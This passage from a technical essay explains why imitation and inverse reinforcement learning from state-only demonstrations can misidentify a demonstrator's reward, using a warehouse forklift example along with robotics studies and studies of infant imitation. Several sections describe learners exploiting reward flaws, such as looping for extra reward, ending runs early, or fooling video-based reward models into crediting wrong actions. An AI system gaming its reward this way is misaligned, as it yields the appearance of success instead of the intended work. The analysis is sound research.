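- log(1 − D) − log D can have either sign. AIRL uses this form.

The choice matters when a run can end, because most implementations give no reward after it ends. The learner therefore gains by prolonging the run if every reward is positive, and by ending it as soon as possible if every reward is negative.

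Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, show the first effect with an example of three states. In warehouse terms, the overseer drives from the aisle to the bay and then delivers the pallet, which ends the run. The learner drives to the bay, backs out into the aisle, drives in again and only then delivers. Half of the learner's transitions are drives to the bay, the same share as the overseer's, so the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for them and each earns 0.69. A quarter are deliveries, against half of the overseer's, so a delivery scores ⅓ and earns 1.10. Backing out, which the overseer never does, earns 0. With γ = 0.99, the two runs earn:

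- direct: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 ≈ 1.78
- with one loop: 0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 ≈ 2.44

The learner earns more by looping, even though the discriminator correctly identifies backing out as something the overseer never does. This would be true even for a learner that already matched the overseer. If driving in and delivering each earned 0.69, the direct run would earn 1.38 and the loop 2.05. The guarantee that a perfect match is the best outcome assumes that the comparison covers all of the learner's time, but here it leaves out the time after the delivery.

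Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, calculate when a learner gets more reward from looping for ever than from reaching the goal. They consider an ideal discriminator that gives a reward R for each step the expert would take and nothing for any other. Just before the goal, the learner can finish and get R, or alternate for ever between a step the expert would not take and one it would. With a discount factor γ, looping is worth γR / (1 − γ²), which is more than R whenever γ is above 0.618. At γ = 0.99, looping is worth about 50 times as much as finishing.

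On some benchmarks, the same bias makes a learner look better than it is. In the Hopper task, a run ends when the one-legged robot falls over, so any positive reward teaches it to stay up. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the trained discriminator with one that always outputs 0.5, which gives the robot a reward of 0.69 at every step. Without any demonstrations, Hopper reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than behavioural cloning. A good score on a task like this is therefore weak evidence that a learner has learned anything from the expert.

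The bias hurt performance on tasks that should end quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues had people in virtual-reality headsets steer a simulated arm to touch a block, or to push one block next to another, in as few steps as possible. A learner with the positive reward failed completely when given 600 of these demonstrations.

The negative form has the opposite effect. If a simulator stops the run when the truck hits a rack, a learner that receives a negative reward at every step can avoid much of the total penalty by hitting the nearest rack. AIRL's form can cause the same problem. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the learner from the expert, so nearly every step earns a negative reward, and the learner may learn to end the run early before it learns to imitate.

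Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by treating the end of a run as a state that leads only to itself. They add this state to both the expert's and the learner's data, and the discriminator sets its reward as it does for any other state. The expert finishes its delivery promptly, and the rest of its time counts as time in the end state. A learner that loops spends too little time there, so the discriminator raises the reward for that state. With this change, the learner quickly mastered the arm tasks.

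Jena and colleagues point out that the remedy is flawed because all endings lead to the same end state. In one simple grid world, a run ended if the learner reached the goal or touched lava. In another, it ended when the learner opened any of four doors, although only the red one was correct. The new method settled on poor policies in such tasks. With γ = 0.99, the end state can be worth up to 99 steps of reward, while the step into the lava counts only once. For a forklift, the same mistake would be treating a collision and a delivery as the same ending.

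They recommend AIRL's form of reward instead, because an agent going in a loop then loses as much on each wrong step as it gains on each right one. This form did better than the alternatives in their grid worlds, but their proof assumes that the discriminator already rewards every expert step, which isn't true at the start of training. Recording how each run ended would also help, because the discriminator could then distinguish a collision from a delivery.

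None of this depends on whether the discriminator sees the expert's actions. In the warehouse example, only one action can produce each transition, so the sums are the same either way.

### Telling the expert by the wrong features

Early in training, the learner behaves so differently from the expert that the discriminator can tell them apart by their behaviour. As the learner improves, behaviour becomes less useful for telling them apart, and any other consistent difference becomes more useful. If the overseer's log dates from the summer and the learner trains under winter lighting, the discriminator may end up classifying by the light. The learner can't change the light, so its reward would then no longer depend on how it drives.

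Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) showed in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* that this happens even in a tidy simulation. Their discriminator received single camera frames and none of the expert's actions. For each task, people steered a simulated robot arm through 100 demonstrations, and the learner could earn up to 200 points by completing the task quickly and holding the result. In the simplest task, lifting a red block, an improved version of GAIL scored about 165. When the researchers added a blue and a green block that were irrelevant to the task, the score fell to about 30.

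The discriminator had memorised where the blocks stood at the start of each of the 100 demonstrations. Two checks support this explanation. When the researchers showed the discriminator 25 new demonstrations by people, it classified them as the learner's. The learner also did much better when its training runs started with the blocks in positions copied from the demonstrations. Making the discriminator simpler wouldn't have solved the problem, because it needs the red block's position to be useful.

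Their remedy, TRAIL, requires examples in which only irrelevant features could distinguish the expert from the learner. The first ten frames of each run usually work, because neither has started the task yet. Whenever the discriminator classifies at least half of these frames correctly, training pushes it to stop using the features it relied on. With the extra blocks, TRAIL scored about 180, but only about 10 without random changes to the brightness, colour and cropping of the images.

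Using the first frames is risky when teaching caution. Suppose the overseer walks round the truck before every trip and the camera records it. A learner that skips the walk differs from the overseer in exactly the frames that TRAIL treats as irrelevant, so the discriminator would learn to ignore the inspection. Żołna and colleagues also tried using frames from a robot moving at random in both settings. These worked about as well and would not have this drawback.

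If the expert only looks different, another option is to translate the images. *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model* (Yang, Zu and colleagues, 2026) converts the learner's frames into the visual style of the expert's videos, then rewards the learner according to the probability a video prediction model assigns to the result. This covers differences in colour, in body shape, and between simulation and reality, but it isn't designed for blocks that stand in different places.

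Żołna and colleagues' discriminator would probably have memorised the blocks even if it had seen the actions, since the blocks alone were enough to identify the expert. But missing actions can create a false clue, as Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023) describe in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*. Suppose a truck stops within two metres, perhaps because the driver braked hard or because the floor is unusually dry. If the discriminator sees the short stop but not the pedal, the condition of the floor helps it guess how hard the driver braked, and therefore who was driving. If it also saw the pedal, the floor would add no information. The next state, here the short stop, is a *collider*, a common effect of two causes, and observing a common effect makes its causes informative about each other.

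Ovinnikov and Buhmann's remedy relies on data from several settings, such as different experts or sites. They penalise the discriminator when rescaling its output would improve its classification in a particular setting, since a feature that truly marks the expert should work equally well in all of them. With SAC as the learning algorithm, the penalty raised GAIL's score on the Ant from 2,163 to 4,291, close to the expert's 4,304, and also improved the scores on three other robots.

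The evidence is less consistent than they suggest. Scores varied widely between runs, and in a simple navigation task with two discriminator updates per round, GAIL did better without the penalty than with it at any strength. The algorithm they describe also gives its discriminator the expert's actions, so the results don't test the argument about missing actions.

### When the best imitation is to fail

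In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers a learner that, unlike those discussed so far, can't do everything the expert does. A person stacks blocks in about three seconds in 95% of trials and knocks the pile over in the rest. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks but can knock them over just as a person does. By several natural measures, the robot's best imitation of the person is to knock the pile over every time.

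The divergences used earlier confirm this. A robot that always fails does something the person does 5% of the time, so the KL divergence of its behaviour from the person's is log(1 / 0.05) = log 20 ≈ 3.0. If a robot ever stacks slowly, it does something the person never does, and the divergence is infinite. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which GAIfO minimises, is always finite but ranks the two robots the same way. If a discriminator judged whole trials, a failure would receive a reward of −log(1 / 1.05) ≈ 0.05 and a slow success would receive zero.

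Now suppose the recording shows whether the pile stood at the end, but not how long it took. A slow success then looks the same as a fast one.

| What the robot does | KL, duration recorded | Jensen–Shannon, duration recorded | KL, duration not recorded | Jensen–Shannon, duration not recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 3.0 | 0.59 | 3.0 | 0.59 |
| Always stacks slowly | infinite | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
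| Stacks slowly in 95% of trials, otherwise fails | infinite | 0.66 | 0 | 0 |

The robot learns to do what the person wanted when it has less information about the person. Not seeing the person's actions can help for the same reason, by hiding differences that don't matter to the goal. If the robot's motor commands necessarily differ from the person's, recording them gives the discriminator another way to recognise the robot, even when the blocks end up in the right place.

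Somebody still has to decide which differences matter. Duration doesn't matter when stacking blocks, but a forklift that passes through the same positions as the overseer at twice the speed is dangerous. Discarding information about speed can also make imitation worse. In the 2019 HalfCheetah tests, a version of GAIfO that compared single states did worse than one that compared transitions.

The example is also a worst case. GAIfO's discriminator compares transitions, not whole trials, and a trained network usually gives some credit for a near miss, so a robot that moves slowly along the right path may earn more reward than the calculation suggests. Methods based on the Wasserstein distance give such credit by design, because they measure how far apart two behaviours are. They will rank a slow success above a collapsed pile only when the chosen distance puts the slow success closer to the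 fast one.

*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, another of Christiano's essays on Arbital, gives a video game example. A person plays for points and sometimes collects a star, which the learner can't do. The discriminator may learn to label anyone who collects a star as human. The learner then spends its time trying to collect stars and scores badly, even if it could have scored as many points as the person. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee doesn't apply here, because it requires a learner that can come close to the expert's feature totals.

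Christiano proposes that the demonstrator adapt. The person finds out which behavior identifies them as human, either by inspecting the discriminator or by playing and watching when it labels them "human". They then try to score as highly as possible without getting that label, which here means leaving the stars alone. The discriminator trains again on the new demonstrations, and the cycle repeats until it can't distinguish the learner from the person. If people find it hard to move like a machine, they can give instructions such as "move to point X" to an AI assistant that controls the character.

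This needs a demonstrator who is available and cooperative. Nobody can ask the people in 70,000 hours of Minecraft video to play again without the stars. The demonstrator also has to know which habits they can safely drop. An overseer might be able to stop taking corners in one smooth sweep that the truck can't copy. But suppose the discriminator tells the overseer from the truck because the overseer slows down at the sound of footsteps, and the truck has no microphone. Dropping that habit would make the overseer easier to copy but less safe. The overseer would have to replace it with something the truck can do, such as slowing down at every blind corner.

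In "Against mimicry", Christiano also suggests falling back on maximisation, which means training the robot to score as highly as it can. The score would come either from inferring what the person is trying to achieve or from having someone rate how well the robot reproduces the intended behaviour. The robot would then stack the blocks slowly, but it would also exploit any mistake in the score.

### Newer rewards learned from video

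Many robotics researchers now train robots with a reward model that scores camera images, and keep the model fixed while the robot learns. This prevents the reward from fading to a constant as the robot improves, but a fixed model doesn't correct itself when the robot finds a way to exploit it.

*TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trains such a model on expert videos with no recorded actions. The model takes two frames and predicts how far apart they are in the video, as a fraction of its length, with a minus sign if they are in reverse order. When the robot practises, its reward at each step is the predicted progress from one frame to the next. Moving back and forth gives a total reward of about zero, so the robot has little incentive to loop. With 100 videos per task, the method achieved nearly perfect success on nine of ten simulated manipulation tasks.

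But the robot did not have to infer the goal from the videos alone, because the researchers also gave it a signal whenever it completed the task. The method has trouble with frames that look alike. If a hand reaching for a drawer four steps before the end looks the same as the hand withdrawing one step before the end, the model predicts about 2.5 steps left for both. Giving the model several past frames would fix this example.

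A careful driver's pauses are a harder case. While the driver tests the brake or waits for somebody to cross, successive frames look nearly identical, so the model would predict no progress. A learner would earn nothing for pausing and would get its later rewards sooner by not pausing.

General-purpose models that judge images also make mistakes that a learner can exploit. *RoboReward* (2026) describes Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics, giving full marks to a robot that held a toy monkey above a towel instead of putting it on the towel, and two out of five to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed. In tests reported in *SOLE-R1* (2026), general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini failed as rewards mainly because the robot found behaviour that scored highly without completing the task. A separate error, which recurred in all the models tested, was to give moderate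 credit when the robot was close to the target or in line with it but had not completed the task.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test. The researchers told a simulated robot to open the middle of several drawers when an upper drawer was already partly open. The reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates the probability of success from eight frames. Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of trials and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Training on Robometer's scores raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9. Training on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete raised the success rate by 13.9 points, with no clear change in how often the robot opened the wrong drawer.

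Robometer scored a success above a failure involving the wrong drawer only 54% of the time. It scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but most failures are easy to recognise because the robot achieves very little. The success rate alone also looked satisfactory.

Luo, Xu and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that keeps a policy close to where it started:

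new probability of a run ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

A large β keeps the policy closer to the original. Any outcome that scores better than the runs it can replace becomes more common, even if another outcome scores better still. Opening the wrong drawer scores far above fumbling, so it replaces it. In a second task, stacking a particular cube, the researchers used this rule to predict which of three arrangements would lead the robot to stack the wrong cube more often after training. In that arrangement, training raised the share of trials in which it did so from 20% to 69%, but there was no such rise in the other two.

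The problem also appeared on a real robot arm. The untrained policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of 120 trials, the policies trained on Robometer in 24.2%, and those trained on true completion in 10.0%. The reward model scored opening any drawer too highly. Recording the motor commands would hardly have helped, because the images already showed which drawer had opened.

The researchers fixed this by redrawing the frames before Robometer scored them, returning every object the instruction did not mention to its starting position. A robot that opened the wrong drawer then appeared to have done nothing, and training no longer made that mistake more common. However, the same correction would remove any penalty for damage along with any credit for moving the wrong object. If a forklift told to take a pallet to the loading bay knocked over a rack, the redrawn frames would show the rack still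 upright.

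## What the states reveal about the expert's reward

Many rewards lead to the same behaviour, so even a complete log of the expert's actions would not determine the expert's reward. A log of only positions makes the problem worse, because the learner must also guess the actions or assume that they don't matter to the expert.

### Different rewards, same driving

Suppose a truck can go from the yard to the loading bay by a longer or a shorter aisle, and γ is 0.9. The overseer might have either of these rewards:

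| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Yard to longer aisle | −1 | −1 |
| Longer aisle to bay | 10 | 10 |
| Yard to shorter aisle | −5 | 13 |
| Shorter aisle to bay | 10 | −10 |
| **Total for longer route** | **8** | **8** |
| **Total for shorter route** | **4** | **4** |

The totals discount the second step, so the longer route is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. An overseer with reward A dislikes the shorter aisle, while one with reward B strongly likes driving into it but strongly dislikes delivering from it. The longer route is worth 4 points more to both overseers, so they drive the same way.

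Reward B is reward A plus *potential shaping*, the term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) that AIRL is designed to separate from the reward. The potential Φ is 20 in the shorter aisle and 0 everywhere else. Entering the aisle adds 0.9 × 20 = 18 points. Leaving it a step later subtracts 20, which is also worth 18 after discounting.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which rewards a learner can't tell apart even with unlimited data. One of the experts they consider is *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning it chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × value), where the value is the total reward the action leads to if the expert then acts as well as possible. With β = 0.35, the overseer takes the longer route on 80% of trips if its value is 4 points higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that this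 expert's policy determines the reward except for potential shaping and for moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average.

The brake test is an example of the latter. Suppose again that 20% of starts are rough after a test and 50% without one. An overseer who loses 10 points for every rough start expects to lose 2 points after a test and 5 without. Another overseer doesn't mind rough starts but loses 2 points for testing and 5 for not testing. They behave identically, so an action log would not distinguish them. If the managers bought a truck that always started smoothly, only the overseer who cares about testing itself would have a reason to keep testing.

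If the expert always takes the best action, the learner learns even less. It can infer that the longer route is better, but not by how much. It also learns very little about the reward in places the expert never visits. The learner can infer more from an expert that sometimes takes the worse route, because how often this happens indicates how much worse that route is.

The difference between rewards A and B doesn't matter if the learner only has to drive in the same warehouse with the same discount rate, since both train it to take the longer route. But it can matter if either the warehouse or the discount rate changes. Suppose the managers let trucks turn round in the shorter aisle, which was impossible when the overseer drove there. The learner can't infer the reward for turning round from the demonstrations. If a learner with reward B assumed that turning round lost it 1 point, it would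 drive in and out of the aisle forever, collecting 13 points each time.

Skalse and colleagues also prove a more general result about changed dynamics, for rewards that may depend on the next state. Whatever expected reward we choose for each action whose effects have changed, some reward function gives those values and still fits the original demonstrations perfectly. The demonstrations alone therefore can't guarantee anything about how the learner should use these actions.

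### A second discount rate or a second warehouse

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the ambiguity with a single formula. They assume that the expert maximises its reward plus a bonus for random actions, with weight λ. If the learner knows the policy π, the dynamics P, γ and λ, then every reward that fits has the form

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′), summed over the next states s′.

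Here v(s) is the total reward, including the bonus, that the expert expects from state s onwards. Any choice of v gives a reward that fits the policy. A warehouse with 100 positions and four actions in each has 400 unknown rewards. The four action probabilities in each position must add up to one, so the policy supplies only 300 independent numbers and leaves the 100 values of v undetermined.

The ambiguity arises because an expert may choose an action for its immediate reward or for where it leads. Observing another expert who weighs the future differently, or whose actions lead to different states, can help separate the two. Suppose a second driver chooses between the routes in the table, with the same reward as the overseer but a γ of 0.6. This driver's totals for the longer and shorter routes are 5 and 1 under reward A, and 5 and 7 under reward B. With β = 0.35 as before, the driver would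 take the longer route on 80% of trips under reward A and 33% under reward B. A few dozen trips would probably be enough to tell which reward is right.

Cao and colleagues give a condition under which two such experts determine the reward up to a constant, which is the best possible result because adding the same amount to every reward never changes behaviour. Their two settings, with discount rates γ and γ̃ and dynamics P and P̃, must be *value-distinguishing*. This means that if two functions w and w̃ satisfy

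w(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ P̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′)

for every state and action, at least one of them is constant. In other words, a change to v that would go unnoticed in one setting must show up in the other.

The table's tiny warehouse doesn't meet this condition, even with two discount rates. Every trip ends in a delivery, so no driver's choice of route can show how much a delivery is worth. The condition requires that the driver can affect where the truck goes in many different ways. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turned the condition into one a computer can check by calculating a matrix's rank, and extended it to any number of experts.

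Meeting the condition is not always enough in practice. If the second driver had a γ of 0.89 instead of 0.6, reward A would still predict the longer route on 80% of trips, but reward B would predict it on 79%, so it would take thousands of trips to tell the two rewards apart. Cao and colleagues warn that errors in the estimated policies can make the recovered reward unstable.

A learner can't recover some preferences, no matter how many experts it watches. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with an *exogenous variable*, such as the weather, which changes over time in a way that depends only on its own previous value. An overseer may hate rain but can't change the weather, so the dislike never affects a choice. Missing this preference is harmless if the learner can't change the weather either. It would matter more if the variable were the number of people on the night shift,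 and the managers later gave the learner control of the staff rota.

Rolland and colleagues also show that the learner doesn't always need the exact reward. They give conditions under which any reward that fits two experts will train an optimal policy in a third environment. For the managers, this suggests recording the overseer in several different warehouses, provided the overseer wants the same things in all of them.

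### What the missing actions add

The results so far assume that the learner knows the expert's policy. The term log π(a | s) in Cao and colleagues' formula comes from the action log, which a record of states can't always replace.

If a brake test leaves no trace in the recorded state, the terms containing v cancel when we subtract the reward for not testing from the reward for testing. If the overseer tests on 90% of starts, then

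r(test) − r(no test) = λ log(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.2λ

If the learner sees only the states, the overseer's share of tests could be anything, and so could the difference in reward. An action log would let the learner work out exactly how much the overseer prefers testing. In general, when actions leave no trace in the states, an action log would completely determine their relative reward.

The usual solution is to assume that the reward depends only on states. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, look for the reward whose best policy makes the expert's recorded actions as probable as possible. That seems to require an action log. But if the reward r(s; θ) depends only on the state and on adjustable numbers θ, the direction in which to adjust θ is

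Eₑ[Σₜ γᵗ ∇r(sₜ; θ)] − Eₗ[Σₜ γᵗ ∇r(sₜ; θ)]

where ∇r(sₜ; θ) is the direction that would most increase the reward for the state at step t. The first average is over the expert's runs, and the second is over runs of the best policy for the current reward. Each adjustment raises the reward of states that the expert visits more often than the learner, and lowers the reward of states that the learner visits more often. Actions do not appear in the formula, so a record of visited states is enough. The learner must still practise in the environment to find the best policy for each reward.

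Assuming that the reward depends only on states makes little difference to scores on standard benchmarks. With one demonstration on each of five simulated robots, the method with a state-only reward scored within about a tenth of the version whose reward could also depend on actions, and did better on two of them. Zeng and colleagues also repeated the damaged-robot test from the AIRL experiments. A new policy trained on their state-only reward scored 188, compared with 130 for AIRL's reward and 320 for the true one.

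These scores show that a state-only reward can fit well, but the expert may still care about actions. Suppose the shorter aisle has five blind corners. The overseer sounds the horn at each one and dislikes disturbing people, so each blast lowers the reward by 1 point. The five blasts account for the −5 in reward A. The position log doesn't record the horn, and a state-only reward can't represent a penalty for using it. The learner can fit the overseer's choices only by giving the aisle itself a low reward, so it mistakes the overseer's dislike of sounding the horn for a dislike of the aisle.

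If the managers put up mirrors so that nobody needs the horn, the shorter route becomes worth 9 points to the overseer, against 8 for the longer one. The overseer switches to it, but the learner keeps avoiding the aisle. In another warehouse, the overseer would avoid routes with many blind corners, but the learner would have no reason to.

An action log might not distinguish a 5-point penalty for the shorter aisle from a 1-point penalty per horn blast. Both fit equally well if the overseer always sounds the horn in that aisle and nowhere else. But the log would at least make the horn a possible explanation, and a route elsewhere with one or two blind corners could then help distinguish the two.

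The log would also let the learner test the assumption that the expert's reward depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues show that such a reward can explain a policy only if differences in how often the expert takes each action match differences in where the actions lead. Testing the brake and skipping the test lead to the same state, so an expert with a state-only reward would do each half the time. If the expert tested on 90% of starts, that would refute the assumption. A learner without the actions has to rely on the assumption and, in a case like this, has no data that could refute it.

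### A wrong model of the driver

To infer a reward from behaviour, the learner needs a model of how people act on what they want. The Boltzmann-rational expert is one such model, but real people don't follow any of the standard models exactly.

Alice has nine days to write a paper. Writing it takes a day of effort, which lowers her reward by 10 points. Finishing is worth 30 points, minus 1 for each day she delays. A perfectly rational person with these values would start at once, because writing today is worth 20 points overall and writing tomorrow is worth 19. A rational person would wait on the first day only if finishing were worth less than the effort, so a learner that sees Alice wait and assumes she is rational concludes that the paper is worth less than 10 points to her.

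But Alice gives half weight to everything that doesn't happen today. Writing today is worth 0.5 × 30 − 10 = 5 points to her, and writing tomorrow seems worth 0.5 × (29 − 10) = 9.5. She puts it off, and the next day she puts it off again for the same reason. On the ninth day she can't wait any longer. Finishing is now worth 22 points, so writing that day is worth 0.5 × 22 − 10 = 1 point to her, and she writes the paper.

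Over eight days, the learner becomes more certain that Alice doesn't care about the paper. When she then writes it, a learner that allows for random mistakes may conclude that she acts largely at random, and then it knows hardly more about her wishes than it did at the start. Recording her key presses would not help, since the learner already knows what she did each day.

Skalse and Abate (2022) found in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that how much error a learner can tolerate in its model of the expert depends on the model and on what the learner needs to know. A learner that assumes a perfectly optimal expert can tolerate no error. One that assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert will still find a reward with the correct optimal policies if, in every state, the real expert takes the best actions more often than any others. Alice doesn't meet this condition, because writing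 was the better choice on each of the eight days she waited. If the learner also needs to rank the worse policies correctly, it can be wrong only about the value of β.

Their 2022 paper also showed that the standard models don't tolerate a wrong discount rate or wrong dynamics. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two rewards by how differently they rank all possible policies, on a scale from 0 to 1. It proves that however small the error in either of these, the distance between the learned reward and the true one can reach 0.5, which Skalse and Abate describe as very large. In 2022, they had expected small errors to do little harm.

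This can happen with the two routes to the bay. Suppose the overseer has reward A and a γ of 0.6, but the learner assumes a γ of 0.9. The overseer's total is 5 for the longer route and 1 for the shorter, a gap of 4, so the longer route gets 80% of trips. With a γ of 0.9, reward B also gives a gap of 4, so the learner may settle on it. But with the overseer's actual γ of 0.6, reward B makes the shorter route better, by 7 points to 5.

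A small error in the dynamics can have the same effect. Suppose the learner believes that 80% of starts are smooth after a brake test. A reward of 100 points for a smooth start and −400 for a rough one would then average zero, and the learner couldn't distinguish it from no reward. If the true figure is 81%, the average is actually 5 points, and scaling up both rewards would make it as large as you like. A learner that works out the dynamics by driving its own truck is likely to make errors of this size about the overseer's.

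Skalse and Abate also prove that a small error in the observed policy can make the inferred reward very wrong. This is because two rewards can rank the routes in opposite orders and still produce almost the same behaviour if the driver hardly cares which route to take.

These are worst cases, and some involve very odd preferences. If the overseer's γ were 0.89 and the learner assumed 0.9, the ranking of the routes would change only if shaping added about 360 points for entering the shorter aisle and took off 400 for leaving it. Few drivers want anything like that, and a learner that ruled out such rewards would be safer. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible rewards for this reason, but point out that the true reward must be among those that remain.

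A more accurate model of people should help too. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which the errors in the inferred reward shrank as the model of the expert improved. A learner that knew about procrastination could interpret Alice's behaviour correctly. Learning the model and the reward together from the same behaviour is much harder. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to separate them. For instance, a driver who pursues a reward perfectly behaves just like one who has the opposite reward and always takes the worst possible action by that reward.

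With video, the learner also needs a model of which movements count as actions. In a recording of two pilots in a cockpit, one might nudge the controls and nod to the other, and both movements are easy to miss. If an intruder attacks one of the pilots, who hits back by reflex, it is unclear whether the blow reveals anything about what the pilot wants. A learner that uses an existing model to label actions has to accept whatever answer the model's makers built in. It can't correct that answer from the video, because the video doesn't show whether the pilot decided to hit back.

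### Ranking what the learner sees

A person who can tell which demonstrations are better can add information that the demonstrations lack. In T-REX, a method Brown, Goo and colleagues introduced in 2019, a person ranks several imperfect state-only demonstrations, and a network learns a reward that gives higher totals to the better ones. The learner then trains on that reward. In several simulated robot tasks and Atari games, it did better than the best demonstration it had seen, because the learned reward was higher still for behavior better than any of the examples. A follow-up, D-REX, did not need a human ranking. It cloned the demonstrator, added increasing amounts of random noise to the clone's actions, and ranked the resulting runs by assuming that noisier ones were worse. However, D-REX needs recorded actions for the cloning.

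The theory behind such rankings usually assumes that people make mistakes. If G₁ and G₂ are the total rewards of two runs, the probability that a person prefers the second is

exp(βG₂) / [exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)]

With β = 0.35, a person would rank two runs correctly 80% of the time if they differed by 4 points, and 94% of the time if they differed by 8. Skalse and colleagues point out that the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart the runs are. A person who never made a mistake would reveal only the order of the runs. That may not be enough when outcomes are random, because the order doesn't show whether a reliably mediocre route is better than one that is usually excellent but occasionally disastrous.

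The length of the recordings also matters. Even with unlimited comparisons of complete runs from the same starting point, the learner can't detect potential shaping. Rewards A and B, for example, give the same totals for both routes. If people also compare short clips, the ambiguity disappears for every transition that can occur. If one clip shows a truck entering the longer aisle and another shows a truck entering the shorter one, a person with reward A would prefer the first clip and a person with reward B would prefer the second. This assumes that people judge only what happens in the clip. If they also think about where the truck is heading, future rewards would affect the comparison again.

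Skalse and colleagues' result also depends on seeing each pair many times and on errors that follow the formula. Rolland and colleagues note that methods based on rankings choose one of the rewards that fit, which may not be the true one.

A ranking can partly make up for missing actions. If the overseer marks down every run in which a driver forgot the brake test, the learner can infer that the log omits something important. But a state-only reward must give the same score to two runs that look identical in the log, so the learner cannot tell what the driver did wrong.

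### What infants bring to a demonstration

People often infer an aim from very little behaviour, even from a failed attempt. In 1995, the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff had 18-month-old infants watch an adult try and fail to do something with a toy. The infants tended to carry out the act the adult had been attempting, although they had never seen it completed. *Dynamical methods for evaluating the time-dependent unfolding of social coordination in children* describes a later version of the task, in which an adult tried three times to pull apart a dumbbell-shaped toy and failed each time.

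A learner that matched the adult's states would also fail to pull the toy apart. To complete the act, an infant must assume something that isn't in the recording, such as that people handle toys for a purpose or that a toy with two ends comes apart. The result alone doesn't show which assumption the infants made.

*What's Special about Human Imitation?* describes a 2002 experiment in which Gergely, Bekkering and Király had 14-month-olds watch an adult switch on a light panel by touching it with the forehead. Infants who saw the adult do this with both hands resting on the table copied the unusual movement. Those who saw an adult pretending to be cold, with both hands under a cloth, tended to use their own hands instead. The researchers concluded that infants expect people to act efficiently. An adult with free hands must have a reason to use the forehead, but an adult whose hands are occupied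 may have had no better option.

An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm makes the same kind of assumption about its expert. The adult's head movement and the result were alike in both versions, and the infants responded differently because of what else the adult could have done.

Later studies cast doubt on whether infants reason like this. *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants* (2012) reproduced the original difference, with 10 of 14 infants copying the head touch when the adult's hands were free and 4 of 14 when they were occupied. But when the researchers first let infants get used to the adult whose hands were occupied, 11 of 15 copied the head touch. That result suggests the unfamiliar sight had distracted the infants in the original version. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (2017) found no significant difference. Ten of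 20 infants copied the act when the adult's hands were covered and 4 of 10 when they were visible, although a real effect could easily go undetected in groups this small.

In 2011, Paulus and colleagues proposed that infants copy an act when their own posture resembles the adult's and the act has a visible effect. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) replied in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation* that other explanations could account for those results. Whoever is right, the infants' response depends on more than the movement they watched. The other factor could be an expectation about efficient action, a resemblance between bodies or where their attention went.

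Infants can also learn more when the adult makes the aim obvious. *What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn How to Use* describes a study of 70 infants aged 16 months, who had to use a rake to reach a toy car. Some saw an adult pick up the rake and pull the car in. For others, the adult first reached for the car by hand and said, "I can't get it". According to *Infants' Understanding and Production of Goal-Directed Actions*, infants were more likely to learn to use the tool when the adult showed the intention first.

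## Learning what the expert avoids

Much of careful driving is avoiding things. The overseer stays out of one aisle and doesn't corner with a raised load or reverse towards people. The ceiling camera shows only where the truck went, so the learner has to work out which unvisited places were off limits.

### Forbidden, useless or merely unvisited

Suppose the overseer makes ten trips to the loading bay and never enters aisle 7. The aisle may be forbidden, it may lead nowhere a truck needs to go, or it may be a good route that none of the ten trips required. To judge between these explanations, the learner has to estimate how often a driver who was free to use the aisle would have used it.

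The driver is again Boltzmann-rational with β = 0.35. If aisle 7 made the trip 4 points better, a driver free to use it would do so on 80% of trips, and the chance of avoiding it ten times in a row would be about one in ten million. If it made the trip 20 points worse, the same driver would avoid it all ten times with 99% probability. Avoiding the aisle is therefore strong evidence of a ban in the first case and almost no evidence in the second. In the second case, the learner also can't tell whether the aisle is useless or just unvisited, because that depends on trips the driver didn't make.

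### Forbidding what the expert passed up

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines the field as using expert demonstrations to infer the implicit constraints that experts obey. Most methods assume that the learner knows the task reward, such as points for fast deliveries, and needs to infer only the constraint.

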